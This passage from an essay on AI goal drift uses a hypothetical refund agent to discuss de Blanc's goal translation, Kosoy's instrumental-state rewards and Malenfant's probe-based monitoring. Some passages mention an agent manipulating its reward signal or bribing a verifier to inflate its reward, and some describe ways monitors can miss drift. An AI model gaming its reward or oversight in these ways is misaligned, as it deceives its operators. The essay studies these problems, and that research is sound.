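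A more likely failure occurs when the agent learns a distinction that its old model lacked. At launch, the refund agent's model contains claims with a receipt, where paying is worth 1, and claims without one, where paying is worth −1. The agent later learns that some receipts are forged. If claims with forged receipts behave mostly like those with genuine ones, φ might match them 90% with "receipt" and 10% with "no receipt". Paying such a claim is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the agent pays it even though its goal has not changed.

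The shop presumably cared about receipts because they showed that the customer had bought the item, but this reason isn't in the old model. An agent that refuses forged receipts does what the shop wants but departs from the translated objective. If the shop used the translation to put both objectives on the same states and then compared them using a reward distance such as STARC, it would count this improvement as goal drift.

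Designers could instead define the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since its inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers want changes in the world. Any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might manipulate it.

### Rewards tied to possible experiments

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) allows rewards that the agent can't see when it earns them, but requires them to depend on something the agent could find out. She defines a state, which she calls an instrumental state, by the probability of every observation after every possible course of action. Two situations are the same instrumental state if these probabilities are the same in both.

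Suppose the refund agent can check a purchase by asking the customer for a receipt or by asking the manufacturer whether the serial number matches a sale. Each check either confirms the purchase or doesn't. If only the next step matters, an instrumental state consists of two numbers, the chances that each check will confirm the purchase. A genuine claim might have the state (0.95, 0.98), and a claim with a forged receipt might have (0.95, 0.02).

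If the reward for paying a claim is the second number, the agent can reorganise its concepts as it likes without translating from its old model, because any model that predicts the outcome of the manufacturer's check assigns the claim a reward. A reward equal to the first number would also remain defined after a change of concepts, but it would treat genuine and forged receipts alike, so the shop still has to choose the right experiment.

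The construction requires the reward for a mixture of possibilities to be the average of their rewards, weighted by probability. If a claim is equally likely to be genuine or forged, the manufacturer has a 0.5 chance of confirming it, and its reward must lie halfway between the rewards for a claim that is certainly genuine and one that is certainly forged. Otherwise the reward would depend on a difference that no observation could reveal. Kosoy proves that every continuous reward of this kind equals the expected score from some experiment that the agent could perform and that is certain to end. In one of her examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't observe its reward until it has weighed them.

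She also shows that without such an experiment, an agent can keep losing reward indefinitely. In her example, one of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent always sees the same thing and never learns which is which. After the first step it can expect only 0.5 per step, whereas an agent that knew the answer would get 1. With γ = 0.99, the expected loss is 49.5 out of 99.5. Similarly, Kosoy's definition doesn't allow a reward that distinguishes between the honest and dishonest customers whom de Blanc's method could swap.

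Instrumental states also help when histories never repeat. The refund agent can't have the same history twice, but two histories can lead to the same instrumental state if they imply the same predictions about everything the agent might do. A policy could then count as stable if it treated such histories alike. But confirming that two histories are equivalent would require running every possible experiment on both. In a large world, the agent can run only a few, and running one usually rules out another.

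Like de Blanc, Kosoy assumes fixed sets of actions and observations, so a new photograph tool is a problem here too. An experiment may also spoil what it measures. In another of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them makes the machinery ruin them. Rewards of this kind can't depend on events that the agent could never observe, such as what happens after its own destruction. A bodyguard robot would therefore have no reason to sacrifice itself for its client, since every outcome after its destruction would look the same to it. If the refund agent could permanently bribe the manufacturer to confirm every serial number, the bribe would raise its reward, because the experiment would then really give a better result.

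The largest gap is in translating the designers' goal, which they write in their own concepts, into a reward on instrumental states. Kosoy suggests looking for the simplest reward that agrees with the original wherever the original applies, but leaves the question open. She also sees no reason why de Blanc's translation should produce a reward that respects averages. An agent with an instrumental reward can keep its goal through any later change of concepts, but this first translation still has to be right.

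### What fixed probes can and cannot replace

In the meantime, the shop can compare versions of the agent by running each one on the same fixed probe set, starting every test from a saved copy. The comparison then doesn't depend on any situation recurring in daily work or on how either version represents a claim internally.

Probes can also settle some questions about the agent's boundary. Malenfant notes that attributing a change to an agent's partners requires testing the agent with a fixed policy. The shop could save old and new versions of the refund agent and the photograph inspector and test all four combinations. These results for wrongful approvals are invented.

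| | Launch inspector | Current inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Launch refund agent | 1% | 3% |
| Current refund agent | 2% | 5% |

Changing only the inspector adds 2 percentage points, and changing only the refund agent adds 1. Changing both adds 4, so one point appears only when the two new versions work together. Testing each new version with the other agent's old version would miss that point.

Some evidence suggests that probes can give an early warning. In one of Malenfant's experiments, a controller had to keep a simulated system within fixed limits. His monitor repeatedly tested the same range of starting points and calculated the share from which the system would stay within those limits even under the worst disturbances. He fixed the analysis in advance and ran it on 64 new simulations. The monitor predicted failures with an average precision of 0.592 (a perfect ranking would score 1),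 compared with 0.355 when a falling reward was used as the warning sign. Intervening when the monitor gave an alarm raised the average reward from 0.460 to 0.994, almost the best possible.

A test with learning partners was less clear. In a simulated foraging task, the measure he had chosen in advance scored 0.526, worse than the 0.743 for a falling reward. A different measure, chosen afterwards, scored 0.971 on the same eight pairs of agents, a result he calls exploratory. The controller is also the easier case, because one range covers every starting point that matters, while no probe set covers every refund claim that matters.

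A probe can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Malenfant shows that a pattern can remain in every successful run while success becomes arbitrarily rare. Suppose the shop monitors "inspect, then pay", and the inspector becomes so slow that only 5% of valid claims are paid before the deadline. Every one of those payments follows an inspection, so coverage remains at 100%. The shop would also have to monitor the success rate.

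The hardest cases for a fixed probe set are claims that nobody could have described at launch. If the agent begins to accept videos as evidence, the shop can write new probes that include videos, but the frozen launch version of the agent may not be able to open the files. Even if it can, its answers show only how an old network responds to an unfamiliar input, and nobody at the shop approved those answers as a standard. For these claims, someone has to decide what the original goal requires before the shop can measure whether the agent has kept it.
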